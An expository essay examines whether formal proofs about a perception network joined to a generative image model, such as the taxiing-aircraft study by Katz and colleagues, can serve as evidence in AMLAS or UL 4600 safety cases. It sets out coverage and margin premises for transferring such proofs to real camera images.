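# Arguing that a generative model is adequate in safety cases for machine-learning perception

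## What a safety case is, and what it means to verify a network through a generator

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Regulators and standards bodies require one in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, and developers now write them for cars and aircraft that rely on cameras. These vehicles use a perception network, a neural network trained on example images, to turn the camera's output into an estimate (such as the distance to an obstacle), a detection (such as a pedestrian and their location) or a control command.

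The usual evidence about a perception network is a set of test results. Formal verification instead provides a mathematical proof that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. For images, that set is hard to define. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proposed defining it with a second neural network, called a generator, and proved their result for every image the generator can produce. Most of the difficulty lies in determining whether such a proof has any bearing on a real camera, which the proof itself does not establish.

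### Why a proof needs a description of the inputs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The verification tool then returns yes or no, and a no normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the usual shorthand, $E, M \models P$, which means that the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$ in the environment $E$. Including $E$ makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit, and a proof holds only for the environment as specified.

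Writing a specification for a computer chip or a device driver is manageable because the boundary between the system and its surroundings is well defined. Some neural networks are nearly as easy to specify. ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes as input a few numbers that describe an intruding aircraft and its position. Engineers can therefore write a safety property as a set of inequalities, and researchers have proved several such properties for a neural-network version.

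Camera images are harder to specify as inputs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single high-definition video frame holds over six million values. Every array of pixel values is technically an image, as *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) observes, but few arrays make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. Even a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 possible shades has about $10^{308}$ variants, almost all of them static. To specify the inputs from an aircraft's camera, Katz and colleagues would have had to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

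Defining a runway in pixels is hard. A runway is a grey strip with a dashed white line down the middle, and geometry can determine which pixels the line occupies from the aircraft's position and orientation. But the shade of grey depends on the light, whether the strip is wet, and how much tyre rubber has built up, so "wet" and "rubber" need definitions in pixels too. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem and illustrates it with pedestrians. One can write a logical formula in which a pedestrian has legs, a torso, arms and a head, but each of those words then needs its own formula, which is no easier to write. A formula that picked out the pedestrians in any image without error would also make the network unnecessary, because it would already be a perfect detector.

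Researchers disagree about how feasible it is to write a formal specification for a perception network. *VERIFAI* (2019) calls a specification for such components "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, accept that bounds derived from geometry work well in structured settings such as runway landing and lane keeping, but find that they work poorly elsewhere. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, and giving the perception network no specification of its own. The property then doesn't have to define a pedestrian, but the proof still needs an environment model, because whether the car keeps its distance depends on what images the camera delivers as the car moves.

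### Why small pixel changes are not enough

Much of the research on verifying image networks has avoided the question by starting from one photograph. Take an image $x_0$, allow every pixel to change by at most $\varepsilon$, and prove that the network's answer stays the same:

$$C(x_0 + \delta) = C(x_0) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $C$ is the network and $\delta$ is the change. The set of inputs is now well defined, but it is tiny and specific to that one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

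Among the results from 2019 and earlier that Girard-Satabin and colleagues review, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.006 for small colour photographs. If black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.006 is about one and a half of the 256 shades. A skid mark makes a much larger change, turning pale concrete almost black, and rain alters most of the frame at once, in a pattern. Raising $\varepsilon$ enough to include the wet runway does not help, because this adds more meaningless images than images of weather. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.5, the set around every photograph contains the same blank mid-grey picture, so no network could pass the test on two photographs that call for different answers.

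Katz and colleagues likewise object that noise misses variations such as lighting conditions and skid marks. Two years later, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, found that most certification research still covered only pixel changes, blurring and a few geometric operations. They instead used a generator to represent changes in weather and style.

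### What a generator is, and what joining it to the network achieves

Girard-Satabin and colleagues had already proposed the central idea, which is to include the source of the images in the proof. A driving simulator takes a list of settings (how many pedestrians, where they stand, what the weather is) and returns a picture, so one can prove a statement about all settings instead of all images. The settings also specify where the pedestrians are, which makes it possible to write down the property to be proved. However, a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and tools that verify neural networks can't process a rendering engine because it isn't a neural network.

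A generator is a learned substitute small enough for those tools. It is a neural network that takes a few numbers and returns a synthetic sensor image. Some of the numbers give the state of the scene, such as the distance to an obstacle. The others are latent variables, which account for whatever else can differ between images taken in the same state, such as the light or the stretch of runway in view.

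Many of these generators are trained as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish real training images from generated ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In the conditional version, both networks also receive the state, so the generator learns how the scene looks from a particular position, not just how such scenes look in general. After training, engineers discard the discriminator.

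Joining the two networks is then straightforward. The generator outputs one value per pixel and the perception network takes one value per pixel as input, so the engineers feed the output of the first directly into the second and treat the pair as a single network, with the pixels as an intermediate layer. In the study by Katz and colleagues, of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, four inputs (two for the state, two latent) replaced 128 pixel values. A method that cuts each input into ten intervals would then have $10^4$ boxes to examine instead of $10^{128}$.

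Someone must still choose the latent region, the bounded set of latent values that the proof will cover, and researchers disagree about how to handle this. In an ordinary GAN a latent variable has no physical meaning. Geng and colleagues object that engineers therefore have to set its bounds wide, so the proof must cover far more images than the camera would ever produce. They drop latent variables altogether, so that each state produces exactly one image. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, reply that such a generator has no variation left to verify. They train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, so that a box of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions. This seems the better direction for anyone who has to explain the proof to an outsider, because a safety assessor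 can interpret a range of light levels but not a latent value between −0.8 and 0.8.

### What the verification tool proves

Given the joined network and a box of inputs, a verification tool computes bounds on the output that hold for every point in the box, not just those a test would sample. It typically carries bounds forward layer by layer, always rounding outwards. If the resulting range is acceptable, the box is verified. If the range is too wide, the tool splits the box and tries again. A box is falsified if a search finds an input that fails, and unresolved if time runs out first.

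A moving vehicle creates a feedback loop, because each command changes the vehicle's state and so the next image. The tool therefore divides the possible starting states into cells, bounds the commands the network can issue from each cell, works out which states the vehicle could reach next, and repeats the process.

Akinwande and colleagues applied this kind of verification to a car that must stop short of a stationary obstacle. They divided the car's possible states, defined by distance and speed, into 10,000 cells and used a GAN to generate greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. They verified 6,536 cells and falsified the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The best earlier verifier had left 3,868 cells unresolved.

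A successful result of this kind is a conditional certificate: a proof that the perception network behaves acceptably on every image the generator can produce from a stated latent region and set of states. With $f$ for the perception network, $g$ for the generator, $S$ for the set of states, $Z$ for the latent region and $\Phi$ for the property, it reads

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z:\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s,z))\big).$$

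For a moving vehicle $\Phi$ concerns the whole path, and the latent values may change at every step.

No real camera appears in that formula. Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in it, and that no formal guarantee ties the generator to the camera it replaces. Their measurements show that verification can be complete even when the generator's images differ substantially from the frames it is meant to reproduce. The GAN used in the fully resolved braking problem scored 0.449 for structural similarity to frames kept out of training, where identical images score 1. A newer generator for the colour version scored 0.823, but 1,825 cells remain unresolved there, nearly all because the analysis has not reached them yet. The comparison frames came from a driving simulator, so even a perfect score would not show how closely the generated images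 match those from a real road.

### Safety cases and how engineers write them

When a certificate depends on a condition, that condition must be stated somewhere visible, and a safety case is meant to be that place. Engineers often draw a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company.

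The example below uses a pedestrian detector. The 50-metre requirement and the rule about bounding boxes, the rectangles a detector draws around what it finds, come from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The other entries are invented for illustration.

| GSN element | What it holds | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
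| Goal | A claim | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it in their correct position |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of the claim | Urban roads, daylight, dry weather or light rain, up to 50 km/h |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to narrower goals | Argue over each kind of weather separately |
| Sub-goal | A narrower claim | In light rain, no bounding box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian |
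| Evidence (in GSN, a "solution") | A reference to an item of evidence | Report of tests on photographs taken in light rain |
| Assumption | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | The safety engineers derived the 50-metre requirement correctly |

Solid arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows attach the context and the assumptions. The notation does not make an argument true, as SCSC itself warns, but it helps a reader find weaknesses. For example, a detector that draws no boxes at all satisfies the sub-goal in the table, since none of its boxes is too large. The argument needs a further sub-goal about missed pedestrians, and a reviewer can see that without knowing anything about neural networks.

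The context entry in the table is a rough operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is allowed to operate, such as place, weather, light and speed. The argument holds only under those conditions. An ODD describes the world in ordinary terms, whereas the latent region of a conditional certificate is a range of numbers fed to a generator, and the proof does not include a way to translate between them.

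The detector's requirements come from AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage process for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. The stages cover the case's scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment, and each has a reusable argument pattern in GSN. The team works through the stages alongside development and may return to an earlier one after a bad result. Hawkins and colleagues restrict the method to the component itself, so the safety requirements of the whole vehicle have to come from elsewhere. They aim it mainly at networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service.

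UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories first published it in April 2020, and the third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard concerns the quality of the argument and prescribes no technology or pass-or-fail test. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of the firm Edge Case Research said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The scope statement of UL 4600, formally titled *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable case.

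Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector obtains a conditional certificate and files it as evidence under the light-rain sub-goal. A reviewer will want to know how the generator's latent values relate to rain at a real crossing. The developer can write "the generator represents what the camera will record" as an assumption, which leaves it unsupported, or as a goal, which needs its own evidence. If it is a goal, how can anyone show that the generator resembles the world, and who has to do so: the team that trained it, the team that ran the proof, the vehicle's manufacturer or an outside assessor?

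## From generated images to real ones: the claim that has to be argued

Anyone arguing that a generator resembles the world first needs an exact account of what the proof covers. The taxiing study by Katz and colleagues is a good example because they describe its limits in some detail and other researchers have since repeated parts of it.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis at 5 metres per second down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers describe its state: the crosstrack position $p$ (how far it is to one side of the centreline) and the heading error $\theta$ (the angle between its nose and the centreline). The perception network estimates both from the camera image, and a fixed rule converts the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ into a steering angle:

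$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta .$$

Katz and colleagues worked entirely in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They put the aircraft in 10,000 random states, up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, and recorded an image in each. They cropped the images, converted them to greyscale, shrank them to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted each image's brightness so that its pixels averaged 0.5. They then trained a generator on the processed images, with $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables as its inputs. They intended the latent variables to capture how far along the runway the aircraft is, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view.

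Most verification tools could not handle this generator's layers, so the team trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator's output (a technique called distillation). They then ran the proof on the smaller network.

The proof divides the range of each state variable into 128 equal intervals, giving 16,384 cells, and bounds the steering angle in each cell over the whole latent region. A cell counts as safe if no chain of possible cell-to-cell moves starting there leads off the runway, whose edges are 10 metres either side of the centreline.

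The aircraft stays on the runway from any crosstrack position if its heading error is reasonably small. The inconclusive starting states on the runway are near its edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, less than 10 degrees off course, reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, give 20 seconds for both the original analysis and their repetition of it, so anyone citing the figure in a safety case should name the version it comes from.

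### Conditions on the result

Anyone who quotes this as "the aircraft stays on the runway" leaves out several conditions:

- All the images came from a simulator. The team did not compare the generated images with photographs from a real wing camera.
- The images show a single 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway. Other weather and other times of day remain future work.
- The latent values run from −0.8 to 0.8, although the generator trained on values from −1 to 1. While looking at early verification results, the team noticed artefacts in images from the edge of the range, so they cut it. The cut removes 36% of the latent square.
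- The team measured how well the generator reproduces images on the same 10,000 images that had trained it.
- The proof covers the generator's exact output and makes no allowance for pixel noise.
- The network issues one steering command per second.

How much of the state space can be verified depends strongly on the command rate. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own variant of the method, they could verify 90% of the state space at one command per second, 76% at ten and none at a hundred. Faster commands normally improve control, so the decline comes from the analysis, which rounds outwards at every step and accumulates the error. They then modelled a controller that acts continuously and obtained 84%, but in around 80% of cells the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the approximation behind that figure. A proof for one command per second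 therefore does not cover an aircraft that steers ten times a second, however good the generated images are.

The fidelity measurement has the right form, but it should not have used the training images. For each training image, Katz and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. They could then report the share of training images within any given distance, which they call recall. In the chosen generator's worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle.

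Katz and colleagues assume that the training images represent what the camera will see. Even if they do, a generator usually reproduces the images it trained on better than new ones. Its error should therefore be measured on held-out real images, meaning images from the real sensor that trained neither the generator nor the perception network. Akinwande and colleagues measured the same small generator on held-out frames, but these came from a simulator. They found a root-mean-square error of 0.041 per pixel, which is a distance of about 0.46 across all 128 pixels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This figure is an average, so the error on some frames may be much larger.

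### Why real images fall outside the proof

Even with an excellent generator, a certificate about generated images would not by itself cover images from a real camera. The small generator consists of linear layers with piecewise-linear functions between them, so it can only stretch, bend and fold the four-dimensional box of its inputs. Its images therefore form a four-dimensional sheet in a 128-dimensional space, which has one dimension for each pixel, and the sheet has zero volume in that space. For any single state, only the two latent inputs can vary, so the sheet is two-dimensional.

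A real camera adds a little random noise to each pixel separately. This noise can push a photograph off the sheet in at least 124 independent directions. If pixel values are treated as continuous, the probability that the photograph lands exactly on the sheet is zero.

Digital images are discrete, but counting them leads to much the same result. Four 32-bit numbers have at most $2^{128}$ combinations, so the generator can produce at most $2^{128}$ images for all states together. If noise either leaves each of a photograph's 128 pixels unchanged or brightens it by one shade on a 256-shade scale, that single photograph already has $2^{128}$ versions.

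These near misses matter because the network may give very different answers on nearly identical images. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work on the same taxiing problem that found sequences of pixel noise capable of steering the aircraft off the runway. A certificate that covers only the generator's exact output does not rule out such failures.

### The transfer argument

The developer has to defend the adequacy claim that the generator represents the real operating conditions well enough for the conditional certificate to count as evidence about the real system. Two quantities define "well enough". Coverage is the share of real operational images that lie within a stated distance $d$ of some image the generator can produce for the same state. The margin is the amount of deviation from the generated images that the proof tolerates.

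Take a random moment in operation, and let $s$ be the state at that moment and $x$ the image that the real camera records. As before, $g$ is the generator, $f$ the perception network, $S$ the set of states in the proof, $Z$ the latent region and $\Phi$ the property. The coverage premise is

$$\Pr\big[\ \text{some } z \in Z \text{ has } \|x - g(s,z)\| \le d\ \big] \ \ge\ 1 - e .$$

The margin premise is that the proof also holds for everything within $d$ of a generated image:

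$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z,\ \forall \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le d:\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s,z) + \delta)\big).$$

The network therefore misbehaves on a real image with probability at most $e$. Suppose a real image $x$ has a generated image $g(s,z)$ within distance $d$, and let $\delta = x - g(s,z)$. The margin premise applies to this $\delta$, and $g(s,z) + \delta$ is $x$, so the network behaves acceptably on $x$. It can misbehave only on real images with no such match, and these have probability at most $e$. Images taken while the aircraft is outside the set $S$ also count as unmatched.

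The certificate by Katz and colleagues has $d = 0$. By the zero-volume argument, almost no real image then has a match, so $e$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Increasing $d$ reduces $e$ but makes the property harder to prove. The recall curve in the study shows how $e$ falls as $d$ grows, since $e$ is one minus the recall at distance $d$. A sample of held-out real images gives a statistical upper bound on $e$.

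The argument so far concerns single images, but the safety claim concerns a whole taxi run. Let $\Phi$ be the condition that the steering command lies within the range computed in the proof for the current cell. If every command satisfies $\Phi$ and the equations of motion are right, the aircraft follows a path covered by the proof. At one command per second, a 16-second run uses 16 images, and the probability that at least one lacks a match is at most $16e$. With $e = 0.001$, this bound is 1.6% of runs. At 20 commands per second, the run uses 320 images and the bound rises to 32%.

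These run-level bounds are valid even when the images in a run resemble each other, but they are then usually pessimistic. A smear on the lens, for example, spoils many images in a single run, so it affects fewer runs than the same number of spoiled images spread over many runs. A developer can avoid this pessimism by counting runs instead of images and estimating how often every image in a run has a match.

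### Where the premises fail

The derivation is short and I see no way around it, so objections have to target the premises.

A fault in the generator can hide a fault in the perception network. Suppose that for input $p$ the generator produces the view from $p + 2$ metres, and that the perception network estimates $q - 2$ from a view taken at $q$. In the joined network the faults cancel, the estimate is $p$, and the verification tool certifies that the aircraft converges on the centreline. With a real camera, only the perception network's fault remains, and the aircraft steers until its estimate is zero, which happens 2 metres to the side of the centreline.

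The premises exclude this case only because the match must be an image generated for the same state. If an engineer searched for the nearest generated image across all states, almost every real image would have a perfect match (the one generated with an input 2 metres off), and nobody would notice the fault. Katz and colleagues hold the state fixed in their search. A large $d$ would not hide the fault either, because the proof would then also have to cover the true view, where the estimate is 2 metres off.

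Holding the state fixed is easy in a simulator, which supplies the exact state with each image. On a real runway, somebody has to measure the aircraft's position. If that measurement is off by half a metre, the engineer compares the photograph with images generated for the wrong position, and a generator whose images are offset in the same way can look correct.

A low average can also hide a high rate of missing matches in one region. Suppose 2% of operational images come from near the runway's edge, and half of those lack a match while all the others have one. Then $e$ is only 1%, but the proof doesn't apply to half the images from near the edge, where a steering error is most likely to take the aircraft off the runway. This is a realistic worry, because Katz and colleagues' worst match came from a state near the edge of their range. They also sampled states uniformly at random, whereas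 an aircraft under a working controller spends most of its time near the centreline. I would want a separate $e$ for each region of the state space, and an overall figure weighted by how often the aircraft visits each region.

If $d$ is too large, the margin premise fails because some picture lies within $d$ of two generated images that require incompatible steering commands. A large $\varepsilon$ defeats a proof around single photographs for the same reason. The usable margin is therefore at most half the distance between the two most similar generated images that require incompatible commands. That limit could be small in an 8 by 16 picture, where a single pixel may contain a whole piece of runway marking.

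Avoiding a learned generator removes some of these difficulties. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, construct a mapping from states to images out of geometric perturbations and prove that their method encloses every state the system could reach under that mapping. Adequacy then depends on whether geometric perturbations describe everything that changes the real image, including the shade of a wet runway.

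### Comparing outputs instead of pixels

Pixel distance is a rough guide to what a network will do. A small change in heading requires a steering correction, but it may change fewer pixels than a centreline dash coming into view, which requires none. The alternative is to measure the behaviour gap, which is the difference between the network's output on a real image and its output on the matching generated image.

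The argument keeps its form. With probability at least $1 - e$, some $z$ in the latent region must satisfy $|f(x) - f(g(s,z))| \le b$, and the proof must tolerate any change of up to $b$ in the network's output:

$$\forall s \in S,\ \forall z \in Z,\ \forall v \text{ with } |v| \le b:\quad \Phi\big(s,\ f(g(s,z)) + v\big).$$

Again the network misbehaves with probability at most $e$. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can supply $b$ from a sample of measured gaps.

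For the taxiing aircraft, this margin would be much easier to prove than one in pixels. If the estimates of position and heading differ by at most $b_p$ and $b_\theta$ between the real and generated images, the steering angle differs by at most $0.74\,b_p + 0.44\,b_\theta$. The engineer can widen the range of angles in every cell by that amount and recompute which cells the aircraft could enter next. A pixel margin would put back the 128 inputs that the generator was meant to keep out of the verification problem.

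Katz and colleagues offer some informal evidence of this sort. The network's estimates scatter around the true values to a similar degree on generated and simulator images, and simulated runs from nine starting positions look similar with either kind of image. But this evidence does not bound the gap, because two sets of estimates can scatter equally widely and still disagree in a particular state.

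Geng and colleagues make the behavioural comparison part of training. Their generator has to match the camera only in what the controller responds to, so they penalise differences in the controller's output as well as in the pixels, and weight each pixel by how much the output changes when they cover the area around it. On MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a hilltop, a generator trained on the pixels alone had a mean squared pixel error of 0.0023 and an average error of 0.248 in the controller's action, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the penalty on outputs reduced the action error to 0.018, even though the pixel error rose slightly, to 0.0029. The difference between the car's path with the generator and its path with the simulator's camera fell from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%.

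The argument requires a stronger guarantee than an average. An average gap of 0.018 guarantees only that at most one image in ten has a gap above 0.18. The "real" camera in these experiments was also a simulator.

When Geng and colleagues raised the penalty on outputs far enough, the pixel error rose to six times its original value while the controller's actions stayed accurate. They observe that the generator then fits the controller instead of the camera. Evidence about the behaviour gap therefore applies to only one version of the perception network, and the developer has to collect it again after retraining. Evidence about pixel coverage remains valid after retraining, and only the proof has to be repeated. For a network that changes every few months, I would keep both kinds of evidence. The pixel evidence is also easier to apply to a detector, because the gap between finding a pedestrian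 and missing one has no obvious numerical measure.

### Two properties of a learned set of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, had already asked what conditions a learned set of images must satisfy to stand in for a real one. Their generator takes a photograph, instead of a state, and a latent vector, and returns an altered version of the photograph, for example in fog or under different lighting. The learned set contains every version the generator can produce from latent vectors up to a chosen length $\epsilon$. They train the generator on pairs of original and altered images.

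They define two properties for such a pair. The set has the necessary subset property at error $\delta$ if it contains an image closer than $\delta$ to the altered one. It has the sufficient likelihood property if latent vectors drawn at random from the region give the altered image at least a stated probability density. The necessary subset property corresponds to a match in the coverage premise, with $\delta$ in place of $d$. The likelihood property has no counterpart in the transfer argument, which doesn't depend on how often the generator produces an image.

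Wong and Kolter prove that one kind of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, acquires both properties if its training goes well. During training, a second network, the encoder, takes both images of a pair and outputs a distribution of latent vectors that should reproduce the altered image. Training reduces the average error of the images generated from this distribution, and also the mismatch between the distribution and the region from which latent vectors will later be drawn.

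The central part of the cloud that holds half its probability must contain at least one vector whose error is at most twice the average, since otherwise the average would be higher. The mismatch limits how far this vector can lie from the centre of the latent region. If the average error is small, a region with a large enough radius therefore contains a latent vector that nearly reproduces the altered image, which is the necessary subset property. A second theorem bounds the average error over random draws, but this bound is larger by an exponential factor.

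The theorems apply only to pairs on which training reached the required values, so they guarantee nothing about a kind of weather absent from the data. They also don't apply to a GAN such as the one in the taxiing study. Wong and Kolter therefore also measured the errors on test images. The table gives mean squared errors per pixel, averaged over the test set.

| Test images | Closest generated image | Random generated image | Furthest generated image |
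|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated, resized and moved | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Small colour photographs with 12 computer-made corruptions, such as fog and blur | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Real scenes under 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

(For the lighting images, the appendix appears to swap the headings of the last two measures; the table follows the main text.)

The lighting result is the most relevant to a real camera because it comes from photographs of 30 scenes that the generator had never seen. The errors would be large as margins in a proof. A mean squared error of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.07 per pixel, or 18 of 256 shades if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A margin wide enough to reach a typical test image would be more than ten times the 0.006 in the proofs that Girard-Satabin and colleagues reviewed.

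### Omitted images and surplus images

A generator can omit images that the camera will record, and it can produce surplus images that the camera never will. Omissions are the dangerous fault for a proof over all generated images. If the generated images include all the real ones, whatever holds for every generated image also holds for every real one, however many surplus images there are. If some real images are missing, this inference is invalid, but the verification tool's output looks the same. The proof may even become easier, because there is less to prove.

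In the taxiing study, for example, Katz and colleagues tried training the small generator directly against the discriminator before they settled on imitation. The generator learned to produce only views of the gaps between centreline dashes, a failure known as mode collapse. Its images were plausible enough to fool the discriminator, but a proof based on it would have covered no image with a dash in it. The team caught the failure by looking at the images, and their recall measure confirmed it.

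The size of the latent region can also cause omissions. Among Wong and Kolter's corrupted photographs, each type of corruption occupies its own range of distances from the centre of the latent space. They set the full radius at 28, the smallest that held every example in a validation set. Reducing it to 5 leaves out snow, frost and fog but keeps all the motion blur. They could certify a classifier against these corruptions on 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9 and on none at 10.2. About half of the corrupted images lie within 3.9, so someone could truthfully describe the smaller region as covering half the corruptions, even though the certificate would include none of the snow, frost or fog.

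This is why Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, at least when the purpose is to resist attacks. They also don't consider a generated image faulty just because it is distant. A digit rotated to the left is far from the same digit rotated to the right, but both belong in the set.

Surplus images can widen the bounds on how well a system meets its requirement. When Geng and colleagues compared a GAN with their own latent-free generator, the GAN's bounds were 1.9 to 69 times as wide. A failure found through surplus images may also be spurious. The car fails on generated images in the cells of the braking problem that Akinwande and colleagues falsified, but a developer would still have to check whether a camera could take those images before redesigning the brakes.

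Good training does not prevent surplus images either. Wong and Kolter point out that a generator's error can be small on average but very large in a small part of the latent region. Sampling would probably miss that part, but a proof over the whole region must cover it. Katz and colleagues seem to have met this problem at the edge of their latent range. They narrowed the range, which was reasonable, and checked that recall did not fall significantly. But they chose the cut after seeing verification results, and a less careful team could keep trimming the region until the proof succeeds. A developer should choose the latent region before the final proof, or measure coverage again afterwards on held-out real images.

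Coverage alone is easy to inflate by broadening the generator. A generator that could produce every possible array of pixels would have perfect coverage, but the proof would then fail, because no useful network behaves acceptably on every array. The two premises are therefore much more convincing together than either is alone, provided that both use the same latent region and the same $d$.

That protection disappears if the developer estimates a failure rate by sampling generated images instead of proving a result. Suppose a tenth of real images show a wet runway and the network fails on half of those, so that it fails on 5% of all images. If the generator can produce every kind of real image but shows a wet runway only 1% of the time, the estimated failure rate is 0.5%. Surplus images can also distort the estimate. If half of all generated images were impossible pictures that the network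 handled correctly, the estimated rate would halve.

The sufficient likelihood property addresses part of this problem by requiring real images to appear reasonably often among random draws. For a usable bound, the developer also needs to know how badly the generator can under-represent any kind of image. If no kind is more than $M$ times as common in operation as among the generated images, the real failure rate is at most $M$ times the estimated one. In the wet-runway example, $M$ is 10 and the bound gives the correct 5%, but finding $M$ requires knowing how often the real runway is wet.

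## Placing the claim in an AMLAS or UL 4600 safety case

The two premises of the transfer argument need separate places in a safety case because they need different evidence. A verification tool can settle the margin premise, which is mathematical. The coverage premise concerns a real camera, so only measurements can support it. The argument pattern for AMLAS's verification stage has a place for each.

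### The AMLAS verification pattern

The pattern starts from goal G5.1, that the network satisfies a particular safety requirement. The team may support this goal with tests, formal verification or both, and must justify the combination. The table takes the elements that matter for a generator from the 2025 version by Paterson and colleagues, paraphrases them and applies them to the taxiing aircraft.

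| Element | Claim | Taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| G5.4 | Formal verification demonstrates the formally specified properties | The aircraft's crosstrack position stays within 10 metres of the centreline |
| J5.2 | Those properties sufficiently represent the intent of the safety requirement | "Within 10 metres" is a fair translation of "stays on the runway" |
| G5.7 | The results prove that the properties hold | The tool's results for the 16,384 cells |
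| G5.8 | The formal model sufficiently represents the network and its operating environment | The small generator can stand in for a real wing camera |
| G5.6 | The test platform sufficiently represents the operational platform | X-Plane 11 can stand in for a real aircraft during tests |
| G5.9 | The test data suffice to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context | The test images include wet runways and low sun |

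The margin premise belongs under G5.7 and the adequacy claim under G5.8. Although the generator is part of the formal property, the adequacy claim does not belong in J5.2, which is about what the property means. For example, a reviewer might object to J5.2 because one of the wheels leaves the runway before the aircraft's centre does, which has nothing to do with images. A GSN justification is also only a statement of reasons, so an adequacy claim placed there would have no evidence beneath it.

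Besides covering the generator, G5.8 requires the tool to have analysed the network that the aircraft will carry. Paterson and colleagues would rerun the verification on the deployment hardware if, for example, a team developed a network with the software library TensorFlow and deployed it with TensorFlow Lite, which stores the network's weights at lower precision. A proof about the original weights does not cover the compressed network, so the team must either repeat the proof or show that compression changes the output by less than the margin. The image processing matters too, because a flight computer that crops the camera's picture differently would give the network images that the proof did not cover.

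Hawkins and colleagues make this part of the argument compulsory in their 2021 guidance. They reserve "shall" for required elements, and they write that the validity of the formal model "shall therefore be demonstrated", because any such model rests on assumptions and abstractions about the network and its environment. Under G5.8, the team must show that these assumptions are valid. The guidance leaves G5.8 undeveloped, with no sub-goals or list of suitable evidence, so developers have to meet this requirement without a prescribed method.

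The 2025 version goes a little further. Its diagram appears to support G5.8 with a "verification data justification", the document that also justifies the choice of test images. This suits a proof built around individual photographs, where the choice of photographs decides which conditions the proof covers. It isn't enough for a generator, because the document may show that the team photographed the runway in rain, at dusk and from every position even if the generator cannot produce an image of a wet runway. The team also has to measure how far the photographs lie from the generated images. The document is still useful, because a coverage figure from badly chosen photographs means very little.

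Hawkins and colleagues also require the developer to report evidence in terms that make sense to a safety engineer, and to show that it covers every relevant kind of variation and their combinations. This requirement will be hard to meet with many generators. A range of latent values does not meet it, so the developer has to translate the range into light levels, surface conditions and positions along the runway, and give evidence for the translation.

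### A hand-built model in the generator's place

The 2025 version illustrates formal verification with a detector that must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. Paterson and colleagues propose DeepCert, which combines the network with a model of how fog changes an image, where $\epsilon$ is the amount of fog. For each photograph in the verification set, DeepCert can prove that no amount of fog below $\epsilon$ causes a misclassification. In their illustrative plot, the detector meets its requirement up to $\epsilon = 0.5$. If fog never gets that thick in normal operation, the developer may argue that the detector is robust enough.

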